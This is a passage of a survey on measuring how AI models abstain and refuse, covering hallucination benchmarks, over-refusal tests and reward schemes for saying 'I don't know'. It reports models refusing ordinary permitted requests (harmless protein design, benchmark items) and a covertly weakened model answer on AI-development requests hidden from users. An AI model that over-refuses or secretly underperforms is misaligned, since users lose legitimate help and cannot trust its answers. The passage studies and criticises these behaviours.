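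Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, which makes ordinary questions more realistic than open-rubric ones. So a model usually has to infer the stakes from the context. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a wrong birthday, which may be harmless in casual use but could be harmful in a hospital that needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. Testing whether a model can tell such cases apart would require questions with realistic contexts and a different penalty for each context.

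### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, reports both net score and hallucination rate in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty and ambiguity. Models answer from memory, without web search.

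The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that is 40% sure therefore can't tell from the prompt whether to answer. At the benchmark's actual penalty of one point per error, it should abstain.

Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partially correct answers and abstentions both add 0 points to the net score. In one example from the grader's instructions, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The reply is that the model doesn't know but the answer could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but the grader must mark the reply as not attempted. A user would learn more from that reply than from a bare "I don't know", but both score 0. A less specific answer can score lower. When the reference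 answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, "1.5" counts as incorrect and loses a point.

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only 3 of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 48% of the rest. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave wrong answers to 81% and 64% of the rest, respectively.

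Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. They point out that no model came close to this, as the highest abstention rate was 58%. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. In the example of 100 questions, that would give the calibrated model 50 points, the guesser 40 and the dodger 23.5. A model that always abstained would still score 0, but fewer real models would score below it.

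#### The revised version

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, revised ones that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Net scores were 2 points lower on average because the questions changed.

In the results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, so a model can no longer compete by mostly abstaining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

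Fable 5.2's figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it doesn't get right. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, yet it has the best net score. Both figures are accurate, but a user with a hard question is likely to care more about the net score, which accounts for how rarely the model fails.

Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can probably answer few of the questions correctly and achieves its low hallucination rate by abstaining on most of them, which may be what it should do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to work out how confident to be. The hallucination rate can't distinguish a small model that abstains because it can't answer from a large one that abstains on questions it could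 answer, but a forced-answer test could.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the calibrated model learns the answers to 10 of the 35 questions on which it abstained. It now has 65 right, 10 wrong and 25 abstentions. Its hallucination rate rises from 22% to 29%, because the same 10 errors are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right.

### Do leaderboards still ignore abstention?

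In the 2025 announcement, Kalai and colleagues complained that adding a few tests that reward admitting uncertainty was not enough while the main scoreboards kept rewarding lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis has since partly addressed this complaint. Its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, combines nine evaluations, and AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, that 15% consists of 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination", which is 1 minus the hallucination rate.

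The table shows how many index points each model in the example would earn, with a silent model for comparison.

| | Accuracy (out of 10) | Non-hallucination (out of 5) | Total (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Calibrated model | 5.5 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| Dodger | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Silent model | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The combination ranks the calibrated model first, which the hallucination rate alone doesn't do. The hallucination rate has enough weight to affect the ranking. A difference of 20 percentage points in that rate changes the index by one point, which was Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra (58 to 57) when version 5 came out.

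However, the formula can reward a very accurate model for withholding a right answer. Take a model that, like Fable 5.2, gets about 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong. It scores 7.9 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points. If it abstains on one of the questions it got right, it scores 7.8 + 5 × (1 − 12/22) = 10.07. It loses 0.1 points for accuracy but gains about 0.13 for a lower hallucination rate. In general, if *w* is the share of wrong answers and *m* is the share of questions the model doesn't get right, withholding a right answer raises the score when *w* is greater than about 2*m*². The gain here is too small to matter in practice, and there is no sign that any developer has exploited it. Net score avoids this problem because withholding a right answer always lowers it by a point.

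Most of the index gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions that makes up 10% of the index, counts only right answers, so an abstention earns no more than an error. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, it argued for treating knowledge differently on the grounds that a model should never make up facts, whereas an attempt that might fail can still be useful in other work, such as coding. This argument is reasonable when tests will catch the failure, but it is less convincing for HLE-Diamond, since half of its questions test knowledge.

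The change therefore addresses only part of the complaint from Kalai and colleagues, who wanted existing tests to penalise errors and to state the penalty. A prominent leaderboard now gives weight to abstention, but through one component of a separate test.

### Risk–coverage curves

Each score so far describes a model at the one threshold it used. A *risk–coverage curve* shows how the model would perform at every threshold. The evaluator gets an answer and a confidence score for each question and ranks the answers by confidence. They then compute the selective risk for the most confident answer alone, for the top two, and so on until coverage reaches 100%.

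The guesser, the calibrated model and the dodger could all lie on one such curve, the guesser with a selective risk of 40% at full coverage, the calibrated model with 15% at 65% coverage and the dodger with 11% at 28% coverage. They would then have the same knowledge and the same ability to tell their better answers from their worse ones. They would differ only in how many questions they chose to answer, and the curve doesn't show which point on it each model chose.

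To compare models with a single number, researchers often compute the area under the curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets this area as the expected selective risk if someone picks the coverage at random. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommended it as a main measure, partly because coverage determines how many cases people must handle by other, usually expensive, means. The area also works for tasks where answers can be partly right, such as outlining an object in an image.

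Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of answers accepted so far, starting with the most confident, so an early error counts heavily. They propose dividing by the total number of questions instead, which gives the "generalized risk", the same quantity that conformal risk control limits.

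Suppose a model answers five questions and gets one wrong. The table shows the two averages over the five levels of coverage, depending on where the wrong answer falls in the confidence ranking.

| Rank of the wrong answer | Average selective risk | Average generalized risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5 (least confident) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

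Moving the error from first to second place improves the usual average by 0.20, while moving it from fourth to last improves it by only 0.05. The generalized version improves by 0.04 for each place the error moves down. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six datasets, and switching to their version substantially changed the rankings on five.

Someone who will act only on a model's most confident answers might want errors among those answers to count for more. The usual formula does give them extra weight, but its arithmetic sets the amount without regard to the stakes. Both versions also average over every level of coverage, including levels that no user would choose. Neither would identify a model that evades questions, since a model that ranks its answers well gets a good area however few of them it actually gives.

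### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model's decisions to abstain match what it knows, without using a separate confidence score. Its *Refusal Index*, which concerns abstention despite the name, is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means there is no relation. The index is designed to stay the same if a prompt merely makes the model more cautious.

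A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so they estimate the correlation in four steps:

1. Run the test with abstention allowed.
2. Repeat the questions on which the model abstained, with a prompt that requires an answer.
3. Count the questions in each of four groups: answered and right, answered and wrong, withheld and right, withheld and wrong.
4. Assume that a hidden tendency to abstain and a hidden tendency to err together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Find the correlation *ρ* that best fits the four counts, and convert it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2).

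For the calibrated model, the counts are 55, 10, 5 and 30, which give an index of about 0.88. For the dodger, they are 25, 3, 35 and 37, which give about 0.62. The guesser has no index because it never abstains.

The index ranks the two models in the right order, but the number of right answers the dodger withholds doesn't lower its score. If it still abstained on 72 questions but got all 28 of its answers right, its index would be 1, even though it would be withholding 32 right answers, more than half of what it knows. The index is designed to measure how well a model chooses which questions to abstain on, not how many it abstains on. The example also shows that three errors can make a large difference on a test of 100 questions, so the index needs a much larger test.

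Pan and colleagues calculated the index for 16 models, the newest from 2025. To see whether it stayed stable, they ran five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of abstention. The standard deviation across prompts, divided by the mean, averaged 0.09 for the index, 0.31 for accuracy and 0.39 for the abstention rate. The prompts therefore changed how often the models abstained much more than how well they chose when to abstain. The index was less stable for Gemma 3 12B, the smallest of the five, at 0.23.

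The variation was 0.22 for the *F-score*, another measure used with SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy among the questions answered. In the example, the guesser scores 60%, the calibrated model 67% and the dodger 39%. The F-score encourages weak models to guess, although this order looks reasonable. One more answer raises the score, on average, whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. The calibrated model gains by answering when its confidence is above 33%, and a model with an F-score of 20% gains when its confidence is above 10%.

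The index also had an 85% correlation with a method that needs more computation, in which Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times and counted the abstentions. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index between models. Claude models and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy predicted, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that developers' training data and methods matter more here than model size.

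Pan and colleagues' evidence that the index ranks models consistently is weaker. Across eight test settings, the agreement between the index's rankings was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random rankings score 0.25. The agreement between rankings by accuracy was 0.87. After they removed the statistical effects of accuracy and abstention rate, the index's agreement was 0.49, and no other measure they compared exceeded 0.39. The index therefore seems to measure something that the other scores don't, but a model's place in the ranking can change a good deal from one test to another.

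The counts in step 3 contain more information than the index. A reader can use them to calculate accuracy, net score or a score with any penalty that suits their use, and to see how many right answers the model withheld. The reader would still need repeated forced answers to find out which of those answers were near-certain.

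## Experiments with harmless requests that look harmful

A forced-answer test can show whether a model knew an answer, but not whether it was right to refuse, which depends on whether answering would have done harm. For example, a model asked how to kill a Python process, programmers' term for stopping a running program, may decline because the question sounds violent. Forcing it to answer would show only that it knew how to stop the program.

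As in the tests with unanswerable questions, researchers use pairs of prompts. Each pair contains a harmless request and a harmful one with similar wording. A model that understands both should, for example, explain how to kill a Python process but refuse to explain how to kill a person.

### Two early benchmarks

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figures of speech ("kill time"), violence in video games and questions about history. They made small edits to these to create 200 unsafe prompts. They read every model reply and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In one partial refusal, the model warned that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggested ways to do it.

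Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 22%. Without its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), it fully refused 14% and partially refused 16%. A small Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best, refusing all but one of the unsafe prompts and fully refusing only 6% of the safe ones. Most of these full refusals were of requests for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models overreact to particular words.

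Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated 80,000 harder ones for *OR-Bench*. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five versions that should be harmless but still sound suspicious. Three other models then voted on whether each version was safe. One prompt that passed was a request for help creating a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the 80,000 prompts.

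The vote sometimes lets harmful prompts through. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, 1.8% of the accepted ones would be too, or more than 1,400 of the 80,000. The benchmark also has a "hard" set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused. Since models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, the hard set could contain a much higher share of them than 1.8%, and the benchmark would count correct refusals of those prompts as errors.

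Across 32 models, the ones that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This suggests that developers were paying for safety with over-refusal. But Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relation between over-refusal and harmful replies in 21 open models (a correlation of −0.03). The two studies measure safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful replies, and a model can reply safely to a harmful prompt without refusing it. Four of their models show the range:

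| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a safe model doesn't have to refuse a lot. The refusal figures are more reliable, because the two judge models Al Hasan and Biswas used largely agreed on refusals but often disagreed on which replies were harmful. Most of the tested models are also small and several years old.

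### Over-refusal in recent models

Leading models now seem to refuse few harmless requests on most subjects. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal on topics covered by its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The exceptions are mostly in biology and cybersecurity, where a detailed answer could do great harm.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful comparison in *RefusalBench: Why Refusal Rate Misranks Frontier LLMs on Biological Research Prompts*, which is unrelated to the RefusalBench on faulty questions. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to a protein from a dangerous pathogen, then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. They sent each request five times to each of 19 models.

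When the target was an ordinary human protein, Kimi K2.6 refused 92% of requests, Claude Opus 4.7 77%, GPT-5.5 58%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 4% and Grok 4.20 3%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 33% of these requests but already refused every request in the riskiest group, so Opus 4.7's extra caution brought no benefit there. Refusing harmless requests is especially disruptive when a model runs a research task with many steps, because one refusal can stop the whole task.

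Many of these refusals may have come from a separate filter rather than the model itself. Safety policy was the reason for 99.8% of refusals by Claude models, and Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign of such a filter. They attribute the refusals to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters before or after the model.

Later tests found the same problem in newer Claude models:

- In *BioFirewall* (2026), models had to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to process 37 of 100 harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet and Opus also refused most of the sequences that stood for toxins, which they were supposed to flag.
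- In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate text-based environments, Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%. Opus 5 refused 64% and Opus 5.5 refused 41%. The system labelled nearly all of these as forbidden cybersecurity content.

The newer versions refused far fewer items in *GlobeBench*, but four in ten is still a lot.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports a test that asks a model to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The order doesn't change how harmful the choice is, so at least one of these rates must be wrong, regardless of which requests one considers harmful. The researchers couldn't find the cause because the safety filter gave no reason.

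Some over-refusals occur because the request is unclear. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that process sound, Qwen3-Omni refused 49% of harmless requests that seemed harmful. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average refusal rate of every model. When a request is unclear, a clarifying question would often be better than a refusal or a full answer.

### How to score partial help

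Refusal test results can depend on how partial refusals are counted, such as "I can't do that, but I can do this". *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own refusals. Changing whether partial refusals counted shifted the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 percentage points. When only full refusals counted, Llama, which rarely gives partial refusals, overtook GPT-5.2 in accuracy.

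Even a graded scale may miss the difference between open and covert refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates the severity of refusals from 1 (no refusal) to 5 (a shutdown that blocks even safe requests). Level 2 covers both a reply that leaves out key details and one that openly declines the exact request but offers a safe alternative. A plain "I can't" with little explanation is level 3, and a firm refusal that cites a policy is level 4. Training a model to minimise this score could therefore discourage it from telling users which rule applies.

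### Requests that call for something other than compliance

Harm is only one reason a model shouldn't simply comply with some requests. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoCoNot, a test set that sorts these requests into five kinds and adds similar-looking requests that a model should answer. The examples below use the dog owner again.

| Kind | Example | Suitable reply |
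|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "What dose should she have?", without her weight | Ask for the weight |
| Unsupported | "Listen to her cough", sent to a text-only model | Explain that it can't process sound |
| Indeterminate | "Will she still be alive in five years?" | Say that nobody can know |
| Humanising | "Did you have a dog as a child?" | Say that it is an AI |
| Unsafe | "How can I make my neighbour's dog ill?" | Refuse |

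Only the last row calls for a refusal. According to the summary in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024), models rarely complied with unsafe requests but had more trouble with the other kinds, complying with them more often.

### Teaching a model to refuse one topic

When a commercial model refuses a request it should answer, it is hard to tell whether the rule was badly drawn or the training method applied a good rule too broadly. Vasisht and colleagues separated the two with SELECT, a benchmark in which models must decline harmless topics such as rivers. Safety training has little to do with rivers, and the researchers set the rule themselves, so they know which refusals are right. They call this abstention, but it is closer to refusal because the model could answer.

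A model that must not discuss rivers should also decline questions about the Nile, but it should still answer questions about oceans or about bodies of water in general. Vasisht and colleagues took 394 topics from a database that records such relations, and added 156 combinations, such as drinking alcohol in parks. They compared several methods on six models:

| Model and method | Topic refused | Sub-topics refused | Related topics answered |
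|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instruction with examples | 99.7% | 79.6% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, plain instruction | 25.2% | 6.0% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction with examples | 99.4% | 97.6% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, activation steering | 97.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 82.2% | 76.3% | 69.6% |

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, and fine-tuning trains it further on examples. An ideal method would score 100% in all three columns, but no method was best overall. The small Gemma model either did not follow the rule or, once it was given examples, refused about three-quarters of the questions on related topics. GPT-4o followed the rule much more precisely but still answered a fifth of the questions on sub-topics.

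Fine-tuned models did particularly badly with the combinations, answering on average only 48% of the questions on related topics. That is worrying because many real safety rules also concern combinations of things that are harmless on their own. Vasisht and colleagues warn that a model trained to refuse questions about terrorism could also refuse questions about Islam.

The labels are cleaner than in most refusal tests but not perfect. A question about bodies of water in general may call for an answer about rivers, so a model could reasonably decline it. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such rules more precisely.

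### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained earlier models, such as o3, to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. This works poorly when the same information could serve a good or a bad purpose, because the model has to guess the user's intentions from the wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which is based on whether the model's answer would be harmful. The model learns to choose between a full answer, an answer limited to safe general information, and a refusal with a short reason and suggested alternatives.

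During reinforcement learning, each reply receives a score for safety, *s*, and one for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Helpfulness includes both doing what the user asked and helping indirectly, through useful alternatives or a clear and well-reasoned refusal. With invented scores, three replies to a dangerous request might compare like this:

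| Reply | *s* | *h* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Open refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants exact electrical specifications for setting off fireworks. GPT-5 declines to give them, explains that they could enable harm and offers to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

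To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with the new method was safer than the other on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful for harmless and unclear requests, and more helpful by over one point out of four for malicious ones. Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives a higher one.

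Human raters, who judged 2,000 of the prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, also preferred the new method. They rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the older method. They found the new method's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older method's in 30%. GPT-5 also did better than o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

This kind of training rewards a model for giving a reason, but can't ensure that the reason is the real one. The systems that assign the two scores receive only the user's prompt and the final reply, so a plausible false explanation could score as high as a true one. Later methods such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), which keeps a model's refusals but steers them toward explanations and alternatives, also need a separate check that the explanation is true.

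### What developers say a refusal should be

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, says that a model that can't follow an instruction should say so explicitly and then follow the remaining instructions if possible. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should be open about doing so and not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. It should generally avoid deliberate vagueness, though it needn't always explain why it is declining. The constitution also recognizes that unhelpfulness has real downsides, so refusing is not automatically the safe choice.

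Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published principles, using each developer's own model as the judge. The best Claude model scored 84% on Anthropic's earlier constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at avoiding judgmental refusals.

Anthropic itself departed from openness when it released Fable 5 in June 2026 and, without telling users, limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help develop frontier language models. Willison (2026) drew attention to the system card's passage about this limit in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Two days after the launch, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic acknowledged making the "wrong tradeoff". It began openly passing flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and telling developers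 why.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to limit this help, but weakening an answer without telling the user is still evasive, because the user will assume it is the best the model can do. A programmer could spend days on bad advice, whereas an open refusal would have led them to look for help elsewhere. The June change fixed the concealment but did not reduce over-refusal, because it left the threshold for flagging requests unchanged.

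### Reasons to explain less and refuse more

A full explanation can sometimes reveal what the refusal is meant to protect. OpenAI's instruction to be explicit has an exception for privileged information. If a company tells its chatbot not to discuss a planned takeover, answering "I can't discuss the takeover" would confirm that one is planned. A detailed reason can also show someone with bad intentions where the limits are.

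These are reasons to withhold an explanation, but they don't require a false one. The chatbot can reply "I can't discuss the company's plans" whether or not a takeover is under way. "I have no information about that" would be untrue and would leave the user thinking there was nothing to find.

Developers also argue that some unwarranted refusals are worth accepting. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable at cybersecurity, knowing that its filters would block some harmless requests. It says these filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

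The reasoning behind Chow's rule applies here too. If refusing a harmless request costs *C*, answering a harmful one costs *H*, and the chance that a request is harmful is *p*, refusing is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If complying with a harmful request would be 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusal is justified once the probability that a request is harmful reaches 0.1%. Among requests that only just reach that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 would be harmless, and refusing them all could still be right. A high rate of over-refusal therefore doesn't prove by itself that a developer has chosen badly.

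However, *H* should include only the harm that the model's answer adds. If the same information is easy to find elsewhere, *H* may be small and the threshold much higher. Weidener and colleagues consider it an open question whether strict filters in biology prevent much misuse or mainly obstruct research.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, defends the filters on the grounds that without them, users would have had to use the older Opus for everything instead of for perhaps 5% of their requests. The share was far higher for some users, though. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites one testing company that recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The LessWrong argument supports releasing Fable 5 with filters if the alternative was no release, but it doesn't show that the filters blocked the right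 requests.

### Who decides whether a refusal is warranted

Before a model's refusals can be scored, someone must decide which requests it ought to refuse, whereas everyone can agree on the answer to an arithmetic question. When Cui and colleagues chose models to vote on which prompts were safe, they left out Claude 3 Opus because it was too conservative and agreed less with the others. If they had included it, the benchmark might have counted as correct some refusals that it now counts as mistakes.

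The protein-design study shows how much it can matter which requests a model is expected to refuse. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells safe requests from dangerous ones by subtracting its refusal rate for ordinary human proteins from its rate for the riskiest targets. This treats refusing the riskiest group as correct. But those requests have a legitimate research context, and one asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin and could help detect or neutralise it. The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful requests as a separate check. If a model should answer the research requests and refuse only the openly harmful ones, the relevant gap is between its refusal rates for those two groups.

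| Model | Ordinary proteins refused | Riskiest targets refused | Openly harmful refused | Gap if it should refuse the riskiest targets | Gap if it should answer them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% | **79** | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 100% | 30 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% | 13 | **79** |
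| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 95% | 100% | 4 | 5 |

Of these six models, Grok does best under the first standard and Gemini under the second, and the gap is 79 percentage points in both cases. Kimi does badly under both because it refuses nearly everything. The test can identify indiscriminate refusal, but choosing between Grok and Gemini requires judging how much legitimate research to give up to reduce a risk of serious harm.

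In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI defends having its models follow users' instructions outside specific restricted areas. It argues that training them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But deciding what belongs in the restricted areas is also a moral judgment, and researchers make the same kind of judgment each time they label a test prompt as safe or harmful.

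## Training experiments: what happens when abstention is rewarded

Training a model on factual questions avoids the dispute over which requests it should refuse, because a program or another model can compare each answer with a known one. The developer still has to decide what to teach the model about saying "I don't know". Some researchers give it examples of abstention to imitate, while others let it write its own replies and assign each one a reward.

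### Teaching abstention by example

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to guess, because it gives them an answer to imitate even for questions they can't answer. They instead asked the model each training question, then added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on these marked answers.

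R-Tuning teaches hedging more than abstention, since the model still gives an answer. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters became much better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on exam questions from subjects it had trained on, with average precision rising from 52% to 69%. Its ranking barely changed on a simpler set of facts. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later researchers usually mean this version when they compare their methods with R-Tuning.

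The harsher version can cause severe over-abstention. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the set of real Google queries, and then tested the model on multiple-choice science questions. Before training, the model got 82% of the science questions right. Afterwards it abstained on 88% and got 10% right. It therefore went from a correct answer to an abstention on at least 69% of the questions.

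Changing a small share of the training data can shift how often a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, estimated which training examples most affected abstention and rewrote the replies in 2.5% of the data. Four small models declined more unanswerable questions when the new replies were abstentions and fewer when they were answers. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. A developer could therefore accidentally change how readily a model abstains by including a small batch of replies that nobody checked for their effect on abstention.

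### A reward with three values

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several replies to the same question and compares their scores.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with a *ternary reward* of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer with models trained with a binary reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. If a model produces one wrong answer and one "I don't know", both score −1 under the binary reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Under the ternary reward, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely. If the model also produces a right answer, that answer scores higher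 than the abstention, and the model learns to answer.

The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four sets of factual questions, without documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 53% | 15% | −21 |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% | −14 |
| Binary reward | 37% | 63% | 0% | −27 |
| Ternary reward | 31% | 21% | 49% | +11 |

R-Tuning and the ternary reward led to almost the same amount of abstention, but the model trained with the ternary reward got far more questions right and was better at choosing which to decline.

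The binary model answered every question, so its row gives a rough estimate of how the ternary model would have done if forced to answer. If the two would be about equally accurate when answering everything, the ternary model would have been right on only about 12% of the questions it declined. The same estimate is worse, at about 40%, in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who trained the same Llama model with both kinds of reward on Natural Questions. Part of that difference may exist because binary training improved the model's recall, rather than because the ternary model withheld answers it could have given. But an average of 40% could easily include many questions that the model would have answered reliably.

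Pan, Zhao and colleagues point out in *TIAR* (2026) that the ternary reward also fixes the answering threshold. The reward is equivalent to Chow's rule with a penalty of 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *q*, the chance of being right, is above 50%. That threshold is reasonable for trivia, but nothing in this training would lead the model to apply a stricter one to a question about a drug dose.

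### Changing the reward for abstaining

A developer can move the threshold by changing what an abstention earns. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, answering pays when

*q* > (1 + *r*) / 2.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four values of *r* with two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to each question's four options.

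| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At −0.5, neither model abstained, as the threshold implies. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so abstaining is never clearly better than guessing.

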